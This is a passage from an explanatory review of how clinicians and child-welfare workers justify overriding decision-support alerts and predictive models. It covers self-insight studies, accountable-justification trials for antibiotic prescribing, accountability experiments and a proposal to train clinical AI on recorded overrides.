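The last column may understate the doctors' self-awareness. If the 13 facts together explained half of the variation in a doctor's ratings of 130 cases, a weight would have to exceed about 0.13 to be statistically significant. The estimate for a fact with a true weight of 0.10 would miss that threshold about two times in three. The averages are less vulnerable to this problem. Doctors rated diabetes and family history as equally influential, but the average weight for diabetes was two and a half times that for family history.

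The doctors mostly erred by saying they had used facts that the regression suggested they had ignored. They were usually right about the facts they said they had ignored. This is a problem for picklists, because they ask clinicians only what influenced them, which is the less reliable kind of report.

The method assumes that doctors add up the facts in a roughly linear way, so a doctor who follows a different rule could look confused when she isn't. Harries (1995) investigated this in her doctoral thesis, *Judgement Analysis of Patient Management*, and rejected the idea that the mismatch was an artefact of linear modelling. She also rejected the explanation that doctors knew their own policies but couldn't put them into words.

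Two later studies suggest where the mistaken reports come from. In *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* (2000), the researchers let 30 general practitioners choose which information to see about each patient. The facts that the doctors said had influenced them were more similar to the facts they had looked at than to the facts that predicted their decisions. A doctor may therefore remember opening the family history and sincerely report that it mattered, even though it did not change what she prescribed.

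An override reason could go wrong in the same way. A doctor sees in the chart that the patient took both drugs last year and selects "already tolerated". She may have considered the earlier prescription, as she reports, but she would have ordered the drug even without it.

### When reports are reliable

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) explained why people report accurately in some experiments and poorly in others. In their model, people can report information they attended to while thinking, as long as it is still in short-term memory or they can retrieve it later. If asked about something they never attended to, they have to infer an answer. Reports should therefore be best when people think aloud during the task or answer a specific question immediately afterwards.

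Ericsson and Simon cited studies that met these conditions. In one experiment, people sorted cards and stated on each trial the rule they were following. They placed the card according to that rule on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. In another, people gave reasons consistent with what they had done on all but 2 of 1,962 trials. People were deliberately trying out rules in these tasks, so the results may not apply to a doctor who has renewed the same prescription many times. Ericsson and Simon also noted that thinking becomes automatic with repetition, which leaves less to report.

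They thought that many of the questions in Nisbett and Wilson's review invited guesswork. For example, some researchers had asked participants why they took more electric shocks than average. A participant can't answer that from memory, because she never compared herself with the average. Other researchers asked participants how they would have reacted under different conditions, or questioned them too long after the event.

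The override prompt only partly meets these standards. It appears within seconds of the order and concerns one patient and one drug, which should help the doctor remember her reasons. But she can answer "benefit outweighs risk" from general medical knowledge, without recalling anything about this decision. And if she chose the drug at last month's visit, she has to recall what she was thinking a month ago. A question such as "What did you check before ordering this?" would fit the model better than a list of justifications.

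For *GPs' decisions on drug treatment for patients with high cholesterol values*, Backlund, Skånér and colleagues (2004) collected the kind of reports that Ericsson and Simon recommend. Twenty general practitioners thought aloud about six written cases as the researchers revealed more information. Some treated a patient's smoking as a reason to prescribe and others as a reason not to. The Plymouth doctors had also disagreed about smokers. Some told the interviewer that they saw no point in helping people who would not help themselves, so doctors can evidently report reasons that no hospital would put on a picklist.

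The best recent evidence that people know how they decide comes from *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers had Americans make 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, each described by nine attributes, such as a home's size or the quality of a film's plot. Participants then stated how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices, using models that allowed for shortcuts such as looking at a single attribute. Earlier studies had usually assumed that everyone weighed every attribute, but only 40% of these participants did.

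Stated and inferred weights agreed closely. For a typical participant, the correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films, where 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes, and the average guess was 0.44.

Morris and colleagues also included a comparison that Nisbett and Wilson had called for. They showed each participant's choices to another person, who earned a bonus for working out the weights. These observers did worse than the participants, with correlations of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. The participants therefore knew something that an outsider could not infer from their choices.

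This result shows that people can do much more than repeat a plausible story. It doesn't refute the stocking study, because participants reported only on the nine listed attributes and not on hidden influences such as position. The researchers had also told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, an instruction clinicians don't get from any alert.

The doctors in Plymouth may have done worse partly because of their training. Nisbett and Wilson expected professionals who had learned explicit rules to report accurately, because they could recite the rules and would be right if they had followed them. The Plymouth doctors knew that family history was a risk factor but gave it little weight, so reciting the rule made their reports inaccurate. People choosing a flat have no such rules to recite. Override codes are phrased in the language of professional justification, so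 doctors may be especially likely to report the rules they learned instead of how they decided.

### Useful reasons that explain nothing

A stated reason can be worth recording even if it isn't why the person made the choice. *Stranger than Fiction*, an essay on the costs and benefits of everyday confabulation, describes an imaginary shopper, Freya, who picks a nightgown because it is on her right. She doesn't know this and says she chose it because it is softer. The nightgown is softer, although that isn't why she chose it.

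A true "already tolerated" is useful to a pharmacist in the same way, whether or not it moved the doctor.

A constructed reason may also affect what the person does next. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013) used swapped choices to lead participants to think they had chosen a face they had rejected. When participants saw the same pairs of faces again, they became more likely to choose that face. Explaining a choice, or merely believing one has made it, can apparently help create the preference.

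Something similar could happen with a doctor who selects "will monitor" only to clear the screen. She may then remember to order the blood test, which would make the reason true. But the effect could also do harm if she selects "not clinically significant" without thinking, because she may then take the next warning about the same two drugs less seriously. Nobody appears to have tested either possibility in clinicians. A hospital could ask a random half of its doctors for a reason and then compare how the two groups treat their next patient with the same drug combination.

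### Four tests for override data

A reason code looks the same whether or not it gives the doctor's actual reason for the override, but other data might distinguish the two cases.

Record systems can log how long an alert stays open. Adults read about four words a second, so prescribers could read about 20 words in the five seconds they typically spent on the antibiotic alert described earlier. A doctor who closes a long alert in two seconds has not weighed its contents, though she may have considered the risk earlier. A longer time doesn't prove that she deliberated, since a phone call may have interrupted her.

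Comparing the accuracy of the reasons the same doctor gives for quick and slow overrides would be more informative. Researchers have measured how long overrides take, but no study appears to have made this comparison.

If a doctor overrides the same alert twice for the same patient, and nothing relevant has changed, she should give the same reason both times. Some matches will occur by chance, and the kappa statistic corrects for these. Suppose she uses three codes for 50%, 30% and 20% of her overrides. If she picked codes at random at those rates, two entries would match 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 38% of the time. If 80% of her pairs actually match, kappa is (0.80 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38), or about 0.68.

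The test can't show whether a doctor who always clicks the same code means it, because her entries will match each other regardless of what she was thinking. A sincere doctor may also fail the test if she has two good reasons and mentions a different one each time. Hospitals have plenty of suitable data, since one patient often sets off the same alert several times, but nobody seems to have published a comparison of the reasons given each time.

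Researchers can also check whether decisions vary with the facts that doctors cite. In a rough check using the Alabama allergy records, earlier doses made almost no difference to whether prescribers went ahead. But prescribers accepted so few alerts that it would be hard to infer weights for individual doctors as the Plymouth researchers did.

Researchers could test whether a cited fact affected doctors' decisions by removing it, as Nisbett and Wilson did with a passage that readers said had moved them. They could show half of the doctors a fictional patient's chart that records past tolerance, and the other half the same chart without it. Suppose 90% override the alert when the fact is there and 80% when it is not, and 60% of the doctors who see the fact give it as their reason. If the fact never makes anyone less willing to override, it changed the decision of 10% of doctors, so at most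 10 of every 60 who cited it would have decided differently without it.

The other 50 may still have given a true reason. A doctor may act on the patient's past tolerance and also have a second reason, such as the lack of an alternative, that would have been enough by itself. To check, the researchers could ask the doctors who saw no record of tolerance why they overrode the recommendation. If these doctors cite the lack of an alternative and the chart supports it, a second reason is plausible. If they mostly switch to "will monitor" and then order no test, rationalisation or insincerity is more likely.

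The Plymouth study applied a version of this method to prescribing by varying all 13 facts across its imaginary patients. No one appears to have applied it to override reasons, but the simulated patients that Russ and colleagues created for the VA could be adapted to do so.

After entering a drug, a doctor could note any risks she has considered and how she will handle them before she sees the alert. If she writes "on both last year, no bleeding, clotting test Thursday", the alert can't have prompted that reason. If she writes nothing about bleeding and then selects "will monitor", she either thought of monitoring when she saw the alert or took it from the list of reason codes.

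The early note would show which reasons came before the alert, but the doctor could still be rationalising the choice of drug. Writing the note may also change the decision, so researchers could ask a random half of the doctors to write it and compare how many in each group cancel the order.

Backlund's doctors voiced their reasons before deciding, but they received no alert to override. No published study of drug alerts seems to have recorded doctors' reasons before the warning and compared them with the codes they chose afterwards. Collecting reasons beforehand in routine care would mean extra typing for every order, including the many that trigger no alert, so a simulation or a short trial with a few high-risk drugs would be a practical way to start.

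## Requiring a justification that others will read

A doctor who can't say exactly why she made a choice may still choose differently if she expects colleagues to read her explanation. Some health systems have tried to use this effect through accountable justification, which requires clinicians who depart from a recommendation to write a reason that others can read. The main aim is to change the decision, and the recorded reason is partly a by-product.

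### Antibiotics for colds in Boston and Los Angeles

Viruses cause most respiratory infections in adults, and antibiotics don't work against viruses. Doctors often prescribe antibiotics anyway, which exposes patients to side effects and helps bacteria develop resistance. In *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing Among Primary Care Practices*, Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016) tried to reduce this prescribing among 248 clinicians at 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles. They measured how often clinicians prescribed antibiotics at visits for colds, acute bronchitis and flu, which guidelines advise against treating with antibiotics.

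The researchers randomised whole practices to receive none, one, two or all three interventions for 18 months. *Suggested alternatives* showed clinicians a list of other treatments, such as cough medicines, when they entered the diagnosis. *Peer comparison* sent clinicians an email every month or two with their prescribing rate and that of the best tenth of their colleagues. For anyone outside that tenth, the email had the subject line "You are not a top performer", followed by a sentence about unnecessary antibiotics.

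The third intervention was accountable justification, which *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment* (Persell, Friedberg and colleagues, 2013) describes. When a doctor ordered an antibiotic for one of these infections, an alert summarised the guideline and asked her to type a reason if she still wanted to prescribe, with no ready-made answers to choose from. The alert warned her that her text would go into the patient's record, where other clinicians could see it. If she typed nothing, the record would show "No justification for prescribing antibiotics was given". If she cancelled the antibiotic, nothing would appear.

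Prescribers at the VA hospitals could apparently leave the reason blank in the old text box without consequence. Here, colleagues could see when a prescriber left it blank, and that reflected on her.

| Practices | Prescribing rate at the start | Rate at month 18 | Extra fall compared with controls (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 24.1% | 13.1% | |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 5.0 points (−0.1 to 7.8) |
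| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 points (2.9 to 9.1) |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 points (1.6 to 6.9) |

The 7.0-point reduction with accountable justification amounts to one fewer antibiotic prescription for every 14 visits. The confidence interval runs from one fewer in every 11 visits to one fewer in every 34. It overlaps heavily with the other two intervals, so the trial doesn't show that accountable justification worked best.

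Prescribing fell by 11 points in the control practices too, about three fifths of the fall in the practices with accountable justification. All the clinicians had volunteered for a study of antibiotic prescribing and received education on the guidelines, and some may have cut back for those reasons alone. *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (2016) reports a much smaller pilot trial of the same three interventions, in which the prescribing rate for these diagnoses dropped from 24.7% to 5.2% in a year. None of the interventions had a significant effect on that rate, but without a comparison group, any of them could have appeared to cause the drop.

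### A year without the prompts

Linder, Meeker and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing in Primary Care*, followed the practices for 12 months after the interventions stopped. The rates below come from Infection Control Today's *Effect of Stopping Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing* (2017). The starting rates differ slightly from the main trial's final rates.

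| Practices | Rate when the interventions stopped | Rate 12 months later | Gap to controls at first | Gap 12 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 14.2% | 11.8% | | |
| Suggested alternatives | 7.4% | 8.8% | 6.8 points | 3.0 points |
| Accountable justification | 6.1% | 10.2% | 8.1 points | 1.6 points |
| Peer comparison | 4.8% | 6.3% | 9.4 points | 5.5 points |

Accountable justification lost about 80% of its advantage within a year, partly because prescribing in the control practices kept falling. The remaining difference was not statistically significant. According to CIDRAP's *Peer comparison may yield lasting boost in antibiotic stewardship*, only the peer-comparison group still did better than the controls.

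Some rebound may occur after almost any such programme ends. *Antibiotic Prescribing Patterns for Respiratory Tract Illnesses* (2024) covers 29 practices that had received education and peer feedback. Antibiotic prescribing fell from 35.2% of respiratory visits to 23.0%, then rose to 28.9% in the 14 months after the feedback ended, reversing about half of the improvement. The study had no control group, so other changes in those years may have contributed.

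### Harder thinking, an awkward note or a different diagnosis

The prompt may have led doctors to think harder about whether the patient needed an antibiotic. Prescribing rose again after the prompt ended, and most of the advantage disappeared, which is evidence against lasting learning. But doctors may still have reflected while the prompt was in place, because a prompt that makes them reconsider at each visit would also stop working once someone removed it. Ignorance of the guidelines was probably not the main problem, since Persell and colleagues designed the interventions for doctors who already knew them.

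Doctors may instead have cancelled the antibiotic to avoid typing an explanation or having an embarrassing note in the chart. The designers expected the prompt to work by signalling professional disapproval, exposing the decision to colleagues and making the recommended choice take less effort. All three could work without the doctor thinking more about the patient.

Suggested alternatives also put something on the doctor's screen during the visit but did not require a written reason. Its estimated effect was only 2 points smaller, a difference well within the uncertainty, so the written reason may have added little to the effect of the interruption. The comparison isn't clean, because a list of other treatments also gives the doctor something to offer a patient who expects a prescription. Peer comparison required no typing and its effect lasted longest, which suggests that doctors care how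 they compare with their colleagues even when declining to prescribe saves them no work.

A trial could separate the effect of writing a justification from the effect of expecting others to read it. Every doctor would get the same text box, but half would be told that their text will go into the chart and half that the system will delete it. If prescribing fell equally in both groups, that would mean expecting readers made no difference.

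Relabelling is a third possibility. A doctor who wants to prescribe for a bad cold can record it as sinusitis, for which an antibiotic is sometimes appropriate. The visit then drops out of the trial's main measure, and the prescribing rate for colds improves although the patient still gets the drug. It would not take much of this to produce the trial's result. Suppose 13.1 of every 100 visits would have ended with an antibiotic, as in the control practices at month 18. If doctors relabelled *x* of those visits, the measured rate would be

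(13.1 − x) / (100 − x)

This falls to 5.2% when *x* is about 8.3. Relabelling one visit in 12 would be enough, and such a small drop in recorded colds would be hard to distinguish from the effect of a mild winter.

However, doctors who relabelled a visit as sinusitis or sore throat might still have faced a prompt, because the protocol lists both among the diagnoses that could set off the trial's alerts. In the pilot trial, the prescribing rate for sinusitis and sore throat fell from 50.3% to 44.7%, but it should have risen if doctors had moved colds treated with antibiotics into that category. The rate for all respiratory visits combined fell from 38.7% to 24.2%, which moving visits between categories can't explain. These results make widespread relabelling unlikely in the pilot, but they can't rule out the modest amount that would account for a 7-point difference in the main trial.

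The prompt also makes the recorded reasons harder to interpret. For example, doctors might prescribe 13 antibiotics in 100 visits without the prompt, but with it drop the eight they would find hardest to defend. The five recorded reasons would then look better on average than reasons for all 13 would have, even if nobody thought harder or wrote more honestly.

### When accountability improves thinking

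Psychologists have studied in many other settings how having to explain oneself affects people. In a 1999 review, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that it leads to more careful, self-critical thinking only under fairly narrow conditions. People must learn before they form a judgement that they will have to answer for it, and they must not know what their audience thinks. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy and has a legitimate reason to ask. Tetlock told the journalist Julie Beck (2017) that accountability almost always influences decisions but does not always improve them.

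*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) tested the two main conditions with 325 people. Participants gave their views on four political issues, including the death penalty and a freeze on nuclear weapons. Some believed that their answers were confidential. The others expected to justify their views to another participant, and were told that this person was liberal, that they were conservative, or nothing about them. Half of the participants wrote down their thoughts before marking their position on a scale, and the other half marked their position first.

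Raters scored the written thoughts for complexity from 1 to 7. A score of 1 meant that the writer saw only one side of the issue, and a score of 3 meant that the writer recognised at least two.

| Expected audience | Thoughts written before taking a position | Thoughts written after taking a position |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.56 | 1.64 |
| Someone whose views were unknown | 2.05 | 1.39 |
| A liberal | 1.66 | 1.32 |
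| A conservative | 1.76 | 1.47 |

Expecting to face a stranger with unknown views made people's thoughts more complex, but only if they wrote their thoughts down before taking a position. People who knew the audience's views tended to shift their own towards those views. On a seven-point scale where higher scores were more liberal, people who wrote their thoughts first averaged 5.49 if they expected a liberal, 4.37 if they expected a conservative and 4.80 if they expected nobody.

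People who had already taken a position became more one-sided in their thinking than people with no audience, and they did not shift towards their audience's views. Tetlock and colleagues call this defensive bolstering, in which people who have committed themselves spend their effort finding reasons why they were right.

All the accountable participants knew from the start that they would have to justify themselves, but those who took a position first still gave one-sided explanations later. They may have thought more carefully before taking the position, but the researchers collected their thoughts only afterwards. A reason for an override that is written after the decision may likewise be a poor record of the thinking that went into it.

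The gain in complexity was about half a point on a seven-point scale, and a complex view of the death penalty isn't necessarily a correct one. Studies of tasks with right answers have had mixed results. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, cite experiments in which accountability made people's probability estimates more realistic, and others in which it made them more easily distracted by uninformative cues. A doctor who has to defend an antibiotic might, for instance, give too much weight to green phlegm, which sounds convincing in a chart but is a poor sign of bacterial infection. In the two experiments in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy nor strategy use* (2017), having to justify judgements on randomly selected trials lowered participants' confidence on those trials but changed neither their accuracy nor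 how they reached their judgements.

### A prompt that gives away the right answer

An ordinary override screen meets neither of the two main conditions. The doctor learns that she must explain her choice only after she has chosen the drug, and she can see from the alert what the hospital would prefer. Tetlock's experiment suggests that she will mostly look for reasons why her order was right, such as the convenient "benefit outweighs risk."

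The antibiotic prompt met the first condition better than it might seem. The education module had described the interventions at each practice, and a doctor who had already seen the prompt ten times knew before choosing that an antibiotic for the next cold would mean writing a note. But the guideline on the screen made clear what her readers were supposed to think. In these circumstances, Tetlock's model predicts that doctors will conform, which here would mean prescribing fewer antibiotics.

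The software's logs could show whether doctors decided against an antibiotic before or after the prompt appeared. If they cancelled orders after seeing it, prompts would stay frequent while prescriptions fell. If they anticipated it and never ordered the drug, prompts would become rarer too.

Conforming to a guideline does little harm when the guideline is nearly always right, as is the advice against prescribing antibiotics for the common cold. Conforming to drug-interaction alerts is much riskier because many of them are clinically irrelevant. If doctors had to write a note for colleagues every time they ignored an irrelevant alert, some would drop a useful drug to avoid writing it, and a hospital that counted only overrides would record this as an improvement.

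Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, raise a similar concern about organisations in general. In most laboratory experiments that found benefits from having to explain one's decision process, participants did not know what their evaluators considered good practice. Workplaces usually have well-known standards, so the same requirement may only encourage people to show that they followed those standards, even bad ones.

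Patil and colleagues also point out that "justify your views" sounds like an accusation, while "help us to understand why you see things as you do" sounds like curiosity. An override prompt could use the second kind of wording and show the guideline only after the doctor has answered. This should produce more candid reasons, but it would probably prevent fewer prescriptions, since the antibiotic prompt was meant to work partly through disapproval.

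### Asking before the visit has begun

Asking for a reason earlier doesn't help if the doctor has nothing to decide yet. The blood-pressure alert in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* appeared as soon as a doctor opened the chart of a patient with chronic kidney disease and high blood pressure. It recommended a drug and a blood test, and the doctor had to accept the recommendation, defer it to the next visit or give a reason for overriding it before continuing.

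The study calls this required reason an accountable justification, but it was much weaker than the one in the antibiotic trial. The doctor could pick a reason from a list instead of writing one, and the study doesn't describe any warning that colleagues would read it.

The alert appeared 1,243 times. Doctors overrode it 742 times (59.6%) and deferred it 182 times (14.6%). In 650 of the overrides, they said they would measure the blood pressure again, talk to the patient or review the chart. Doctors do these things before deciding on a drug, so most of the overrides in effect meant that the doctor had not decided yet. One doctor typed "Never met him yet. This field is too early".

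Deferring required no reason, and the researchers suggest that some doctors deferred to avoid giving one. The evidence for this is limited, because doctors could have deferred every time but overrode alerts four times as often as they deferred them. Deferring also saved almost no effort, since "remind me next visit" was just another entry to select, and it meant facing the alert again. But a doctor who did not intend to recheck the blood pressure could select "remind me next visit" without making the false statement "will repeat the blood pressure measurement".

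There are also innocent explanations. A visit for severe back pain may leave no time to start a new blood-pressure drug, and in 2021 many patients were returning to the clinic with problems that had built up during the pandemic. The list had no option to bring the alert back later in the same visit, so a doctor who wanted to see the patient first had to override it or defer it to the next visit. In 18 of the 182 cases, doctors deferred the alert more than once. They might have been avoiding it, or the patients might still have had several urgent problems at the next visit.

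A better test would compare what happened at the next visit after a deferral and after an override. If patients whose doctors deferred were as likely to get a new reading or a change of treatment as patients whose doctors overrode, the doctors who chose "remind me next visit" probably meant it. If the deferred patients were much less likely to get either, deferring would look more like a way to avoid giving a justification.

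Requiring a justification for declining a recommendation can also lead doctors to accept it by mistake. Accepting required no explanation, and the alert preselected the drug order. In the following year, the researchers found eight prescriptions that doctors had stopped and marked as errors. In four cases, the patient had notified the doctor. One patient wrote that the visit summary listed losartan, a blood-pressure drug the patient had never taken. The doctor replied that there might have been a misunderstanding and removed the drug.

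In the randomised trial, patients whose doctors saw the alert had a significantly larger fall in blood pressure. But every doctor in the alert group also saw the explanation, the guideline links and the ready-made orders, so the trial can't show whether asking for a reason contributed.

### Colleagues who read the reasons

In the antibiotic trial, other clinicians could read the justification, but nobody was assigned to. Persell's earlier study, *Frequency of Inappropriate Medical Exceptions to Quality Measures* (2010), examined what happens when someone is assigned to read such justifications. It took place at a single US centre that measured its doctors against 16 standards of care for heart disease, heart failure, diabetes and prevention. When the software reminded a doctor that a patient lacked a recommended treatment, the doctor could record a medical reason why the standard did not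 apply, called a medical exception.

A panel of peers reviewed 650 exceptions recorded between February and September 2008. According to Cardiovascular Business' *AIM*, 5.5% were not medical reasons. Of the other 614, the panel judged 93.6% appropriate, 3.1% inappropriate and 3.3% uncertain.

The average is high largely because the panel rejected only 2 of the 336 exceptions for preventive care. Among the 278 exceptions for heart disease, heart failure and diabetes, it rejected 17 and was uncertain about 20, so about 87% were appropriate, which is still a good result.

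In 78 cases, the doctor had recorded that the patient did not have the disease that triggered the reminder. The panel agreed with about 68 of these, based on the reported percentages. Besides excusing the doctor, those entries identified errors in the data that would otherwise have produced more pointless reminders and made the doctor's performance look worse than it was.

The reviewers also sent feedback to doctors whose exceptions they questioned. Doctors changed the patient's care in 8 of the 19 inappropriate cases and in 2 of the 12 uncertain cases that received feedback. This kind of correction is only possible if someone reads the reasons. If a doctor withholds a drug because she wrongly believes it is unsafe for people with diabetes, she may sincerely record that belief for years until a colleague reads it and tells her it is wrong.

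Persell's study can't show whether having readers improved the quality of the reasons, because it had no group of doctors whose exceptions went unread. Typed reasons at the two Saudi hospitals were mostly nonsense, and prescribers in Boston often didn't order the tests they had promised, but the tasks were different. An exception states why a treatment is unsuitable and doesn't commit the doctor to any further action. The fairest comparison in Boston is the reason "patient has already tolerated combination", which also commits the prescriber to nothing further and usually met the reviewers' rather weak criterion.

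Persell's doctors also had more to gain from giving a good answer. An accurate exception could correct their performance figures and make future reminders more relevant, while a drug-interaction code usually changes nothing. Doctors could also be tempted to invent exceptions to improve their scores. The panel saw little sign of this, but Global Family Doctor's *Medical exceptions to quality measures are usually justified* notes that the centre had no financial incentives and that results might differ where money depends on the scores.

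Reviewing every exception meant that the panel read 650 entries to change the care of 10 patients. The researchers concluded that peer review can expose misconceptions but has to become more efficient, and they suggested skipping standards for which doctors rarely record inappropriate exceptions. At this centre, leaving out preventive care would have cut the panel's work by more than half while still catching 17 of the 19 exceptions the panel rejected.

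## Overrides of predictive models: a child-welfare tool and a 2026 clinical proposal

The doctors in Persell's study were responding to written standards of care, so each could say why a standard did not fit her patient. Disagreement with a statistical model is harder to explain, because the model estimates a risk by combining many facts, using weights calculated from past cases, and often displays only the result. A doctor can answer a rule about beta blockers by typing that the patient takes carvedilol, but it is harder to say what is wrong with a score of 17 out of 20. *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a 2025 review, describes a related worry that two physicians who disagree can explain their reasoning and find each other's mistakes, but an algorithm can't adequately justify its reasoning to them.

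Someone who overrides a model and records "disagree" could therefore mean several things. For example, a worker at a child-protection hotline might see a high score for a family that she doesn't want to investigate. She may have extra information, because the caller has just told her that the child moved in with grandparents last week. Or she may distrust the model, perhaps because it gave a similar family a high score last month and investigators found nothing.

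Or she may accept the risk estimate but have different values. If a needless investigation has cost *a* and a missed case of abuse has cost *m*, investigating is worthwhile when the probability of abuse is above

a / (a + m)

A worker who thinks a missed case is four times as bad as a needless investigation should investigate when the risk is above 20%, while a colleague who thinks it is twice as bad should wait until 33%. If both put a family's risk at 25%, they will make opposite decisions.

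Each kind of disagreement needs a different fix. The county could add living arrangements to the model's data, check the model's accuracy for similar families, or decide openly how to weigh the two kinds of error. But the federal taxonomy of override reasons has a single subdomain for a recipient who "disagrees or does not trust the advice", and its domain for values covers only the patient's values.

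Experimental evidence suggests that values and distrust both lead to overrides. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) asked people to make lending decisions using an AI's predictions. They were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation when an explanation showed that it penalised non-White or female borrowers. In *Nothing works without the doctor* (2022), physicians who could no longer follow a system's rationale often went back to their own assessment.

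Explaining an AI's recommendation may make disagreement easier to put into words, because it gives people something specific to dispute, but it may also make them less likely to disagree. In an experiment with 752 people, Chen, Gao and Liang (2025) found that showing the AI's reasoning led participants to make less use of what only they knew (*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*).

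### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a model to help hotline staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. It used county records, such as past welfare cases and criminal history, to predict whether the authorities would later remove a child from home and whether someone would report the child again. For each call, staff saw one score from 1 to 20, the highest that any child involved received on either prediction. If a child scored 18 or more for predicted risk of removal, the screen labelled the case a "mandatory screen-in". A worker could still decline to investigate, but only with a supervisor's approval.

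The county later discovered that a technical fault had distorted some scores. Database queries had wrongly returned zeros for some facts, so the model scored some families as if they had no relevant history. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to study whether staff could tell when a score was wrong. They recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones staff had seen. Their data covered 11,802 calls from January 2015 to December 2017, excluding calls that the law required staff to investigate and calls about families already under investigation.

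| Cases | Share that staff chose to investigate |
|---|---|
| Recalculated score calls for the mandatory label, before the tool | 58% |
| Recalculated score calls for the mandatory label, after the tool | 71% |
| Screen showed the mandatory label | 66% |
| Screen showed the mandatory label by mistake | 57% |
| Screen showed 11 to 15, recalculated score higher | Almost 60% |
| Screen showed 11 to 15, recalculated score the same or lower | Around 30% |

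Staff overrode the mandatory label in 34% of cases overall and in 43% of the cases where the label was a mistake. The 34% includes the mistaken labels, so the gap in override rates between mistaken and correct labels is somewhat larger than 9 points. Supervisors had to approve these overrides, so the rates reflect their judgement as well as the workers'.

Staff could have produced this pattern without noticing any errors. They could still hear the caller and look up the family's history in the county's records, which had the correct values where the model had read zeros. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. A worker who relied on the call and the records would investigate fewer low-risk families even if she never looked at the score. But staff evidently did use the scores, because their choices shifted towards families with high scores after the tool arrived,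 while the share of calls they investigated stayed at around 45%.

Among cases that should have had the mandatory label, staff investigated about the same share whatever score the screen showed. De-Arteaga and colleagues interpret this as a sign that workers compensated for scores that were too low. But if the displayed score made no difference to these cases, it is unclear why introducing the tool raised the share investigated from 58% to 71%. Perhaps the tool prompted staff to check every family's records more carefully.

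Investigators' decisions after visiting a family are a better check than the recalculated score, which can also be wrong. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low and for 15% of the others. This supports the workers' judgement, although nobody knows what a visit would have found at the homes they chose not to investigate.

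The recalculation also has a weakness. It used later records, in which someone may have changed details such as the name of the suspected perpetrator. If an investigation led to such a change, it could have raised the recalculated score and made the decision to investigate look wiser than it was. De-Arteaga and colleagues thought such changes mattered less than the zeros.

### Overrides as evidence without reasons

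The study used no recorded reasons. The pattern of overrides still gave some information about the scores, but a single override is weak evidence that a label was a mistake. Suppose that 10% of the mandatory labels were mistakes (the true share is unpublished). Staff overrode 43% of the mistaken labels, so mistakes would account for 4.3 of every 34 overrides. An override would therefore raise the chance that a label was a mistake from 10% to only about 13%.

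Many overrides together are more informative than a single one. On the same assumption, staff overrode about 33% of the correct labels. If the county suspected errors in one of its databases, it could compare the override rate for labels that depended on that database with the rate for labels that didn't. With 200 labels in each group, a difference between 43% and 33% would be about twice its standard error, roughly the usual threshold for statistical significance.

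But the county would first have to know which database to suspect. A typed reason such as "score seems to ignore three earlier reports" would have shown the county where to look, much as a comment about carvedilol helped the teams in Boston. Hotline staff might have struggled to write one, because the tool showed them only a score, not the facts behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that displaying those facts might have exposed the fault, but they also note that staff might have trusted the display and stopped checking the original records.

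### A proposal to train clinical AI on overrides

If overrides carry information about a model's errors, developers could use them to retrain it. In April 2026, Singh, Gupta and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Learning from Disagreement*. Developers already train language models by asking people which of two answers is better and adjusting the model towards the preferred ones. A clinician who rejects a recommended treatment and chooses another expresses a similar preference, but for a real patient.

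The proposal is for chronic diseases, where the same clinicians see the same patients for years. Its main example is a 67-year-old with heart failure. The system recommends that the primary care clinician start an SGLT2 inhibitor, a type of drug that makes hospital stays for heart failure less likely, but the clinician sends the patient to a cardiologist instead. The system would store the following record:

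| Part of the record | In this example |
|---|---|
| Patient's condition | Heart failure, with current test results |
| Recommendation | Start an SGLT2 inhibitor |
| Response (accept, modify or reject) | Reject |
| Action taken | Refer to cardiology |
| Clinician | A nurse practitioner two years out of training |
| Organisation and payment | The clinic earns more if patients reach health targets |
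| Later outcome | Whether the patient is in hospital within 90 days |

The record includes the action taken because a rejection alone shows that the clinician disliked the recommendation but not what she preferred. A modification is even more informative. If she prescribes the recommended drug at half the dose, the system can learn that its recommendation was nearly right and that the dose should be lower.

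The proposal includes patient outcomes because clinicians can be wrong. Singh and colleagues would leave outcomes out of the main training and use them afterwards to check the model, rejecting it if the actions it favours are associated with worse outcomes. They acknowledge that this requires careful causal analysis. A patient hospitalised after a referral might also have been hospitalised on the new drug, and nobody can observe what would happen under both choices.

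The record has no field for an override reason. The system would instead estimate why the clinician overrode the recommendation and sort the override into one of five categories, each with a different use:

| Category | Example | Use in training |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The patient told the clinician that they don't take their medicines | Add the missing kind of information to the patient data |
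| Judgement | An experienced internist rejects the drug because of a test result | Change what the model recommends |
| Workflow | No time to counsel the patient today | Leave out |
| Protocol | The clinic requires a cardiologist's approval | Add the local rule to the model's data |
| Capability | A nurse practitioner has never started this drug | Offer the clinician more support |

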